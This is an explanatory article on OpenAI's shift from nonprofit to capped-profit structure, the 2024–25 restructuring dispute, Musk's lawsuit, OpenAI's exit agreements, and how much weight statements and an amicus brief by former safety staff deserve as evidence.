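# Collective claims by former OpenAI staff in the 2025 restructuring dispute

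## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the plan to change it

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a nonprofit board has legally controlled the business ever since. In late 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended that control, and in 2025 groups of former employees publicly objected. Twelve of them offered a brief to the federal court hearing a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Ten signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Two watchdog groups gathered staff statements and other records into a collection titled The OpenAI Files. Earlier critics had mostly spoken one at a time as they left, so the joint documents raise the question of whether a claim signed by many people, or compiled from many sources, is more reliable than one person's account.

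### From charity to capped-profit company

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a return. Musk and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, were its co-chairs. Funders pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk.

The founders' lawyer filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days before the announcement. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities. Under the certificate, the corporation has a charitable purpose, exists for nobody's private gain, and holds property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. It has no stock and therefore no shareholders. Under the bylaws, the sitting directors are the only members, and the members elect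 and remove the directors, so the board picks its own successors and nobody outside it can vote it out.

This first certificate, from 2015, stated OpenAI's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. The wording at the centre of the 2025 dispute, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, comes from later articles of incorporation. Former staff and outside experts quoted those articles in their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company acknowledges that it rephrased its mission but maintains that the goal stayed the same.

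By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most capable systems would need far more computing power than they had planned for, and they estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Donations were no longer enough, so OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

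Nonprofit control rested on both the board's right to give orders and an operating agreement that investors and employees had to accept. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the open letter, explained the arrangement in a podcast published by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) as *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*. The agreement put the subsidiary's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter before profit. The Charter is a 2018 statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A private agreement like this gives no public official a right to sue. But it also made the nonprofit the subsidiary's manager, with exclusive authority over its operations, and attorneys general can enforce the fiduciary duty that a nonprofit's directors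 owe.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest when managing their affairs. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, but directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose, so OpenAI's directors had to put the mission first even if investors never made any money. The nonprofit also kept the rights to any AGI, while Microsoft, the largest early backer, had access only to technology short of AGI. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure kept the company focused on its long-term mission.

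It is less clear that the board's legal control worked in practice. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to quit, and he returned within days. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University who appeared on the podcast with Hedley, concluded that investors and Altman would hold considerable informal power over OpenAI no matter how the documents allotted the board seats. This matters for the 2025 dispute, which concerned legal control, because a board can have that control without being able to use it.

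### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares, at a value set by independent advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

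CalMatters (2025) pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not explicitly said the nonprofit would lose control, but the plan is hard to read any other way. OpenAI listed as one of the existing structure's faults that the nonprofit could not "easily do more than control the for-profit". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities.

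The plan would have lowered the mission's priority relative to profit. The operating agreement, quoted in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make money, whereas PBC directors have to weigh the two. Hedley, who was campaigning against the plan, added that only shareholders, not attorneys general, can sue to enforce that balance, and that no PBC has ever been held accountable for getting it wrong. Weiss was more sympathetic to the plan, but he too held that a nonprofit can put its social purpose above everything else, while a PBC balances that purpose against returns and an ordinary corporation has the least room for it.

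OpenAI argued that it had to raise more capital than it had ever imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity and less "structural bespokeness". Weiss explained that most start-up investments fail, so investors rely on very large gains from the few that succeed, and a cap on returns limits those gains. Employees who could work elsewhere for shares with unlimited upside make a similar calculation. He suggested that if a simpler structure made OpenAI a stronger competitor, the company might build AGI on terms that were also better for society. The disagreement is over whether the charitable purpose gains more from a better-funded company or from a charity that can overrule the company.

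### The money that depended on it

Two funding rounds came with conditions. In one, in October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and investors could ask for their money back if the company did not complete its change of structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

The second deal was larger, and its terms are public. On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, part of which it planned to pass on to co-investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) schedules $10 billion for April and up to $30 billion for December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion, reducing the total to $20 billion, if OpenAI's subsidiary had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025. That deadline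 could be extended into early 2026 in some circumstances.

In April 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of the year to secure the full sum. That is accurate, but the published condition is narrower than it sounds. On the public record, investors needed a different division of the profits, which meant changing OpenAI's economic waterfall, the order in which profits flow to the people with a claim on them. OpenAI's waterfall included the caps. SoftBank's announcement does not require the nonprofit to give up control. SoftBank paid the last of its share on 26 December 2025, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), two months after a recapitalisation that left the nonprofit in control, which fits the narrow reading. Investors may have pressed for more in private.

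### The two attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders to take its directors to court, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to do so, so this role falls to state attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan leaked but before OpenAI confirmed it. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

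California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had a separate claim to supervise the nonprofit. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. On 6 December 2024 one of his deputies wrote to OpenAI to ask for its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an explanation of how it meant to move them out of the charity. The deputy cited the "irrevocably dedicated" clause.

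Some charities have lawfully become businesses. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. Critics with this precedent in mind focused mainly on price. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that any business taking control of OpenAI should pay an independent charity a premium of at least $30 billion. Hedley thought the directors had to show that the change would advance the charitable purpose, and that a fair price would not settle this. The difference matters for an attorney general because officials can negotiate a fair price, but on Hedley's view some transfers are unlawful at any price.

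### Musk's lawsuit and the refused injunction

The third body was the federal district court in Oakland, California. Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. He sued in August 2024, and by November his complaint contained 26 claims against Altman, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, the company, Microsoft and others. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to donate by promising a charity that would put people before profit, and had then used the money to build a for-profit business with Microsoft. Nobody disputed that he had donated more than $44 million.

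OpenAI gave a very different account of Musk's motives. Its *Counterclaims* (2025) alleged that the company's other founders had refused his demands for control in 2017 and 2018. It also cited Musk's February 2025 offer, made on behalf of a group of buyers, to acquire all of OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion.

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have barred the conversion until a trial. Courts rarely grant one, and normally only to a party that is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025, but in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust a "toss-up". Musk had no contract or deed of gift, only emails. In one exchange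 from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

She did not decide whether the conversion was lawful. She wrote that if a trust existed, stopping a breach of it would serve the public interest, and she offered an early trial on that claim in the autumn of 2025. The trial was still weeks away on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

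The order also helps show what a court will accept as evidence. On a separate antitrust claim, xAI relied on news articles reporting that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors. The judge gave the articles little weight because they were hearsay (second-hand reports offered as proof of what they describe). She remarked that xAI could not produce a declaration, a written statement of fact for a court signed under penalty of perjury, from even one investor. OpenAI submitted a declaration in which Altman denied the allegation.

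People outside a case can address the judge through an amicus brief, a "friend of the court" filing that the judge may accept or refuse. Delaware's attorney general used one to tell the court about her investigation, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). California declined to join Musk's suit. In April 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office denied Musk's request for relator status, which would have let him sue with the attorney general's authority. *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Tong, Reuters) reported that the office saw no showing of public benefit and thought Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. Former employees who wanted to address the court therefore had to do so in a case brought by a competitor and would-be buyer of OpenAI.

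### Timeline

- 6 December 2024: California's attorney general's office asks OpenAI how it would move assets out of the charity.
- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC that would run the business.
- 4 March 2025: Judge Gonzalez Rogers refuses Musk a preliminary injunction and offers an early trial.
- 31 March 2025: SoftBank agrees to invest up to $40 billion.
- 9 April 2025: OpenAI files counterclaims against Musk.
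- 11 April 2025: Twelve former employees ask the court to accept an amicus brief.
- 14 April 2025: California's attorney general's office declines to join Musk's suit.
- 17 April 2025: Ten former employees and many outside experts address an open letter to the two attorneys general.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control after all.
- 12 May 2025: Hedley and a smaller group send the attorneys general a second letter.
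- June 2025: Two watchdog groups publish The OpenAI Files.
- 28 October 2025: Delaware's attorney general issues a statement of no objection to the revised plan, and OpenAI announces its new structure.
- 26 December 2025: SoftBank completes its investment.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI asks both attorneys general to investigate Musk.
- May 2026: The trial of Musk's suit ends in a verdict.

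## What departing employees said one by one in 2024

Before the joint documents of 2025, OpenAI's safety staff mostly left one at a time and explained their departures individually. Outsiders can test their documentary claims by checking them against published or leaked papers. It is much harder to test first-hand claims about what the speaker saw or heard, or inferences about someone's intentions or character. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell made four of the best-known statements of 2024, none of which relied much on documents.

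### Jan Leike's posts

Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He and co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than any human. Both resigned in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported them the same day.

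Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The first two claims are first-hand. The third, which made the headlines, is a judgement about a whole company over several years, and he gave no example. He cited no documents, and he did not name Altman or accuse anyone of bad faith. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a competitor. That is some reason to discount his general judgement, but less reason to doubt the complaint about computing power, which about 25 people on his team could have contradicted.

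Later reporting supports part of the broader charge. According to the Sun Journal, testers compressed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released days before Leike's posts, into one week despite complaints from employees. This was the first big test of OpenAI's procedure for checking new models for dangerous capabilities. The employees expected the model to pass, so the episode suggests that the procedure had little influence inside the company, but not that the model was dangerous.

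Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and promised rigorous testing of future models. They did not address the complaint about computing power.

### The promise of 20%

Outsiders could test that complaint against a public promise OpenAI made when it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. OpenAI said that, over four years, it would give the team's work a fifth of the compute it had secured by that date. Compute here means access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

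Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount. According to his half-dozen sources, all familiar with the team's work, OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promise implied. They said executives routinely refused when the team asked for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions, the sources said. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. By then the company had disbanded the team and reassigned its members.

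Whether OpenAI had broken the promise by May 2024 depends on how the 20% was to be calculated, which one source told Kahn nobody had ever explained. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the last. At 5% a year, the team would have been due about 4% in the ten months it existed. The sources compared what the team received with the full 20%, so their account does not show that OpenAI was behind that schedule.

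The refusals and the closure are stronger evidence. The promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it became easier to keep as the company acquired more. Yet executives turned down requests from a team that had received far less than the promised total, and OpenAI then dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year period. OpenAI could still have given the promised compute to other alignment researchers, but it gave Kahn no figures showing that it would.

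The sources were anonymous, and no budget document has backed up their accounts. Five said that access to computing power got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which left Sutskever without influence, while another said the problem had been there from the start. Their accounts would probably have matched more closely if they had agreed on a story. But colleagues on one team share a point of view and possibly a grievance, so their six accounts are weaker evidence than six from unconnected witnesses. Kahn's article is already a small pooled claim, assembled by a compiler from several sources, and it made Leike's complaint considerably more credible.

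### Daniel Kokotajlo's loss of confidence

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, worked in its governance division and quit in April 2024. The Decoder quoted him telling Vox that he had hoped OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He said that he and many colleagues slowly realised it would not, and that he lost trust in its leaders.

This is a first-hand account of why he left, which nobody else can check, and also a prediction of how OpenAI would behave in a situation that had not yet arisen. He was harsher in June, when he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. That claim is partly an inference about motive, and it needs more support than he gave in public.

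In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. The magazine listed eight recent departures besides Leike and Sutskever, including the co-founder John Schulman. Outsiders can confirm departures from public profiles, but the proportion depends on whom Kokotajlo counted as working on long-term risk. It is harder to establish why people left. Schulman, who also went to Anthropic, wrote publicly that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

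Kokotajlo's most specific allegation was second-hand. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he told the Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time, but it came up again at the 2026 trial.

He also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement so that he could speak freely, and he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. Someone willing to lose that much almost certainly means what he says, though he can still be wrong about how a company will behave.

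### Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell

The two statements from the autumn were milder. Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and that he had done much of what he set out to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He still encouraged most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it.

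Press coverage made this sound more like an accusation. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had become stricter about what his research papers could contain. In his own post, he called some limits reasonable for a company and mentioned that he had helped write OpenAI's policies on the subject, but said the constraints had become too much for him. News reports can make departure statements sound more critical than they were.

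Brundage had firsthand knowledge of the subject of his main claim, but he gave the public no details of what OpenAI lacked. He wrote that he had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about the gaps, so a more detailed version of his assessment probably exists inside the company, where outsiders cannot check it.

He also announced that OpenAI was breaking up his AGI Readiness team. Its economists would join the chief economist's group, the other members would join various teams, and some projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI later disbanded that team too and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

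Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research, resigned soon afterwards. She posted a farewell message on OpenAI's internal Slack and published it on her blog a few days later, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. She wrote that after Brundage left and the team ended, she could not see a place inside OpenAI for her kind of work, which included tests for dangerous capabilities. She was unsettled by the changes of the past year and the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. She asked colleagues to remember that the mission was more than building AGI, and to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

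Nearly all of this is first-hand and concerns Campbell's own position and feelings. The end of the team is easy to confirm because Brundage had announced it. She did not describe the changes that had unsettled her or blame any individual, and she thanked the company for supporting neglected research. By itself, the message is weak evidence about how OpenAI behaved. Campbell later testified at the 2026 trial.

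### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI's contracts affected who spoke and what they felt able to say. Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024, and five days later she published a second report based on leaked papers. For people who joined after OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the process went roughly as follows:

1. A new employee received part of their pay as equity, in the form of units entitling the holder to a share of future profits. The paperwork stated that anyone leaving had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units. This included vested units, which the employee had already earned. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past events.
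2. When the employee left, OpenAI presented a release that contained much more. It included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, that lasted for life. Another clause kept the agreement itself secret, so a person who signed could not even acknowledge that it existed.
3. OpenAI gave some leavers only seven days to sign, although it extended the deadline for people who objected.
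4. When a leaver resisted, OpenAI could also threaten to exclude them from the company-run sales that were the only practical way to turn the units into money.

The agreement made anyone who broke it liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, according to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Lawyers might well have defeated such a clause in court, but an employee with most of their savings in OpenAI units had good reason not to risk a lawsuit.

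Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Gizmodo contrasted this statement with the leaked papers, which included incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that gave the company power to take back vested equity. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed them. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed exit agreements containing the restrictive terms, one of them as late as April 2024.

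The clauses and the signatures on them are well documented, but the claim that Altman knew how the company was using the clauses is an inference. Executives do sign papers they have not read closely, but it would be unusual to overlook a power to cancel pay that people have already earned. Todor Markov, a researcher who left in 2024, later gave the court a declaration about Altman's honesty on this subject.

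Later in May, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

### How the agreements distorted the record

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, five of whom had so far said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The figure of 500 is an upper guess based on a list of former staff. Piper, replying beneath the post, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. Some people may have stayed quiet because of the secrecy clause. One person who left when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit received an email lifting the ban on criticism, realised that he was still not allowed to mention the agreement, and had to ask the company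 for permission.

As a made-up example, suppose 100 people leave and 40 of them have serious criticisms. If half of those critics would normally speak up, the public would hear from 20. If the agreement silences nine in ten of those 20, the public would hear from only two, and a reader who doesn't know about the agreement could conclude that almost everybody left content.

The people who still speak out are also unusual. Some have no equity to lose, and others, like Kokotajlo, feel strongly enough to risk losing it. So the public record before the release probably understated how many departing employees had criticisms, but it may have overstated how severe a typical criticism was. Employees could praise the company without penalty throughout. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.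 He may have believed it, but a reader could learn little from praise when the company was penalising criticism.

Silence was hard to interpret. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, for example, announced his resignation on a forum in May 2024 under the name William_S and answered "No comment" when readers asked why he had left. One reader guessed that he was under a non-disclosure agreement. A month later, after the releases, he signed a public letter about OpenAI under his own name.

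Non-disparagement agreements were only part of what kept former employees from speaking freely. One who had signed such an agreement commented on the *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* post that she had never worried about the financial penalty and had assumed that reasonable criticism was allowed. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements held people back more, as did the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics and their friends. Brundage and Campbell fit this view, since both were still restrained months after OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause.

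OpenAI's ban on disparagement stopped former staff from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public information. When OpenAI dropped that ban but kept the duty of confidentiality, they could give a general opinion of the company but still could not reveal the internal documents and events that made up most of their evidence. This probably explains much of the vagueness of the 2024 statements, so a lack of detail is not good evidence that the speaker had no details to give.

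### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed as former OpenAI staff. The other six from OpenAI, four of whom still worked there, signed anonymously.

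They argued that AI companies know far more than the public about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons not to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, in their view, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and few rules yet covered the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using vested pay to punish it;
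- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let current and former staff voice such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it would keep engaging with governments and others. It also had a hotline for anonymous concerns.

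Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details and did not connect their worries to particular products or decisions. That criticism is fair on AI risk, where thirteen signatures do not make up for missing facts. But the letter was mainly about restrictions on speech, and the signatories' personal experience and the leaked papers Vox reported on supported their claims about those. Signing together also let current employees take part without giving their names, although readers could not judge what the anonymous signatories could know.

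SB 53, a California law in effect since January 2026, meets some of these demands. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop employees who handle safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to managers or the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not give the same protection to employees who take confidential information directly to the public.

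## The brief of twelve former employees in Musk v. OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, two days after OpenAI filed its counterclaims against Musk, twelve former employees asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to accept an amicus brief opposing the restructuring. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them. They wanted to tell the court how much importance OpenAI had attached to nonprofit control.

Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, named the twelve: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright, Rosie Campbell, Todor Markov, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Richard Ngo, Neil Chowdhury and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy. They included research leads, policy leads and technical staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. NBC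 San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* reported that their request to the court gave 2018 to 2024 as the group's collective time at OpenAI.

At least six of the twelve had already publicly raised concerns about OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had signed the Right to Warn letter under their own names, and Campbell had published her farewell message. Krueger had called for more accountability and transparency, according to All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*. The brief was therefore partly a joint statement by known critics, and treating it as entirely separate from their earlier statements would count some views twice.

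The earliest of the twelve joined OpenAI in 2018, the year Musk left the board and OpenAI published its Charter. Musk and the other founders had exchanged most of the emails central to his case between 2015 and 2017, so the group could describe what OpenAI told its staff afterwards but not what Altman had promised Musk at the start.

### What the twelve argued

The former employees mainly argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role. They supported this with what OpenAI's leaders had told employees. In late 2020, they recalled, Altman stressed at an all-hands meeting how much the nonprofit's governance and oversight mattered for putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term financial gain. Executives repeatedly emphasised the structure's importance to the mission, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees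 back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*. Employees understood the Charter's commitments as binding.

The twelve also wrote that OpenAI staff commonly described the governance structure to job candidates as "a critical differentiating factor" between OpenAI and competitors such as Google or Anthropic. The Decoder reported that this appealed particularly to people worried about AI safety, and that some turned down offers from those two companies because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI ethical. Lessig concluded that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

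The twelve also argued that after a conversion, a company under shareholders' control could no longer credibly make the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor that comes close to AGI first. If OpenAI fell behind, its shareholders would gain from racing to catch up, and the company might cut corners on safety to do it.

Some of this rests on published documents and some on the signatories' memories:

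| Claim | Basis | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter contains a promise to stop competing and assist | Document | Read the Charter |
| Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's main beneficiary is humanity, not investors | Document | Read his testimony |
| The plan would have moved operational control to the PBC | Document | Read OpenAI's announcement of December 2024 |
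| Altman stressed nonprofit oversight at a meeting in late 2020 | Memory | Find a recording, slides or notes |
| OpenAI staff used the structure to attract recruits | Memory | Find recruiting emails, or ask other recruits |
| Some recruits turned down competing offers because of it | Memory, perhaps second-hand | Offer letters would confirm the offers but not the reasons |
| A converted OpenAI would race instead of assisting a competitor | Legal forecast | No test was possible in 2025 |

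The twelve filed their account of the 2020 meeting more than four years after it took place. Not all of them can have attended (Kokotajlo, for one, joined OpenAI in 2022), so the brief does not provide twelve eyewitness reports of what Altman said. But the argument does not depend much on his exact words, because he made a similar point publicly to the Senate in 2023. That statement is also the main reason the recollection is believable.

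The recruiting claim is also plausible, and many other people could confirm or deny it, but it is less clear how widely it applies. Most of the twelve worked on safety and policy, and a recruiter would have had more reason to discuss nonprofit governance with them than with an engineer working on ChatGPT's billing system. Their experience is good evidence of what OpenAI told candidates like them, but weaker evidence of why most of its staff joined.

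### From "critical" to "a violation of the mission"

Even if all these recollections are accurate, they don't by themselves show that removing nonprofit control would violate the mission. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and nonprofit control could be one means to that end, which its directors might lawfully replace with a better one. OpenAI took roughly this position, arguing that it could not raise enough money while the nonprofit stayed in charge, and that the nonprofit's shares would grow in value and pay for more charitable work.

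The recollections do count against that defence. If OpenAI's leaders told staff in 2020 that nonprofit control was critical, and told the Senate much the same in 2023, they needed to explain what had changed by December 2024. Their explanation was that they needed more capital than they had imagined. That explains why investors wanted a different structure, but not what would replace the nonprofit in putting safety first when safety and profit conflict.

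A private message from Altman also supports the employees' account. In an October 2022 text, he wrote that OpenAI had seen no alternative to the capped-profit structure that would both raise enough capital and preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". He added that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI itself published the text in December 2024, and the youth-led advocacy group Encode quoted it in an earlier brief in the same case, attached to its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). Altman makes the same connection between the structure and the mission in the message, though he does not mention recruiting or the 2020 meeting.

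The forecast about the promise to assist a competitor is harder to assess. A PBC's directors must balance profit against the public benefit, so they could probably decide to help a competitor if they judged that the benefit justified it. The twelve claimed only that OpenAI could no longer *credibly* promise to do so, since only shareholders could sue over the decision, and most of them would lose money if OpenAI helped. Their reasoning about incentives is sound. However, nobody has tested the promise, so it is also unclear whether OpenAI would have kept it under nonprofit control.

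An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same". This did not address the twelve former employees' argument, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear.

### Todor Markov's declaration

Lessig's filing included a separate three-page declaration by Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to Anthropic. He spoke for himself there, under penalty of perjury, and he went much further than the brief by accusing Altman personally of lying. His reasoning, as Goldman and Futurism reported it, went as follows:

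1. OpenAI made departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned.
2. When this became public in May 2024, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known about it.
3. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed.
4. Markov concluded that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, and was "a person of low integrity".
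5. If Altman had lied about this, he was "very likely lying" about other important topics, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter.
6. The Charter had therefore been a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic employees, and had put no real check on OpenAI's growth or its pursuit of AGI.
7. The restructuring plan convinced Markov further that OpenAI had used the Charter and mission "all along as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public".

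The early steps of the argument are well supported. Leaked papers document the agreements and Altman's signature. Markov's account of the meeting is first-hand, and the whole company could contradict it if it were wrong. It also matches the denial Altman posted publicly at the time.

The accusation of lying is weaker, because Altman signed the papers that let OpenAI take back vested equity, while the known signature on the exit agreements was Brad Lightcap's. Altman's signature is good evidence that he knew, or should have known, that OpenAI had the power it was threatening to use. It is less direct evidence that he knew managers were using that threat to get lifetime promises of silence. Markov's conclusion is reasonable, and perhaps more likely than the alternative, but the documents do not prove it.

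Markov then generalises from one lie to others. Someone who lies to his staff about one serious matter is more likely than most people to lie about another, so Markov was entitled to trust Altman less. But a chief executive can deny knowledge of an embarrassing practice in a moment of self-protection during a scandal, while misrepresenting his company's purpose for years takes a plan and probably the cooperation of other people, since Altman did not write or apply the Charter alone.

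Markov's strongest language, about a facade kept up "all along", needs evidence that would look different if OpenAI's leaders had been sincere, and most of the available evidence would look the same. OpenAI would have mentioned its Charter to recruits whether it believed in the Charter or was using it as bait. Its leaders might have proposed the December 2024 plan because they had never meant to keep the nonprofit in charge, or because they had meant to and then found that they needed far more money. The text message from October 2022 counts slightly against Markov because Altman privately credited the structure with a safety function, though he could have had his own reasons to say so.

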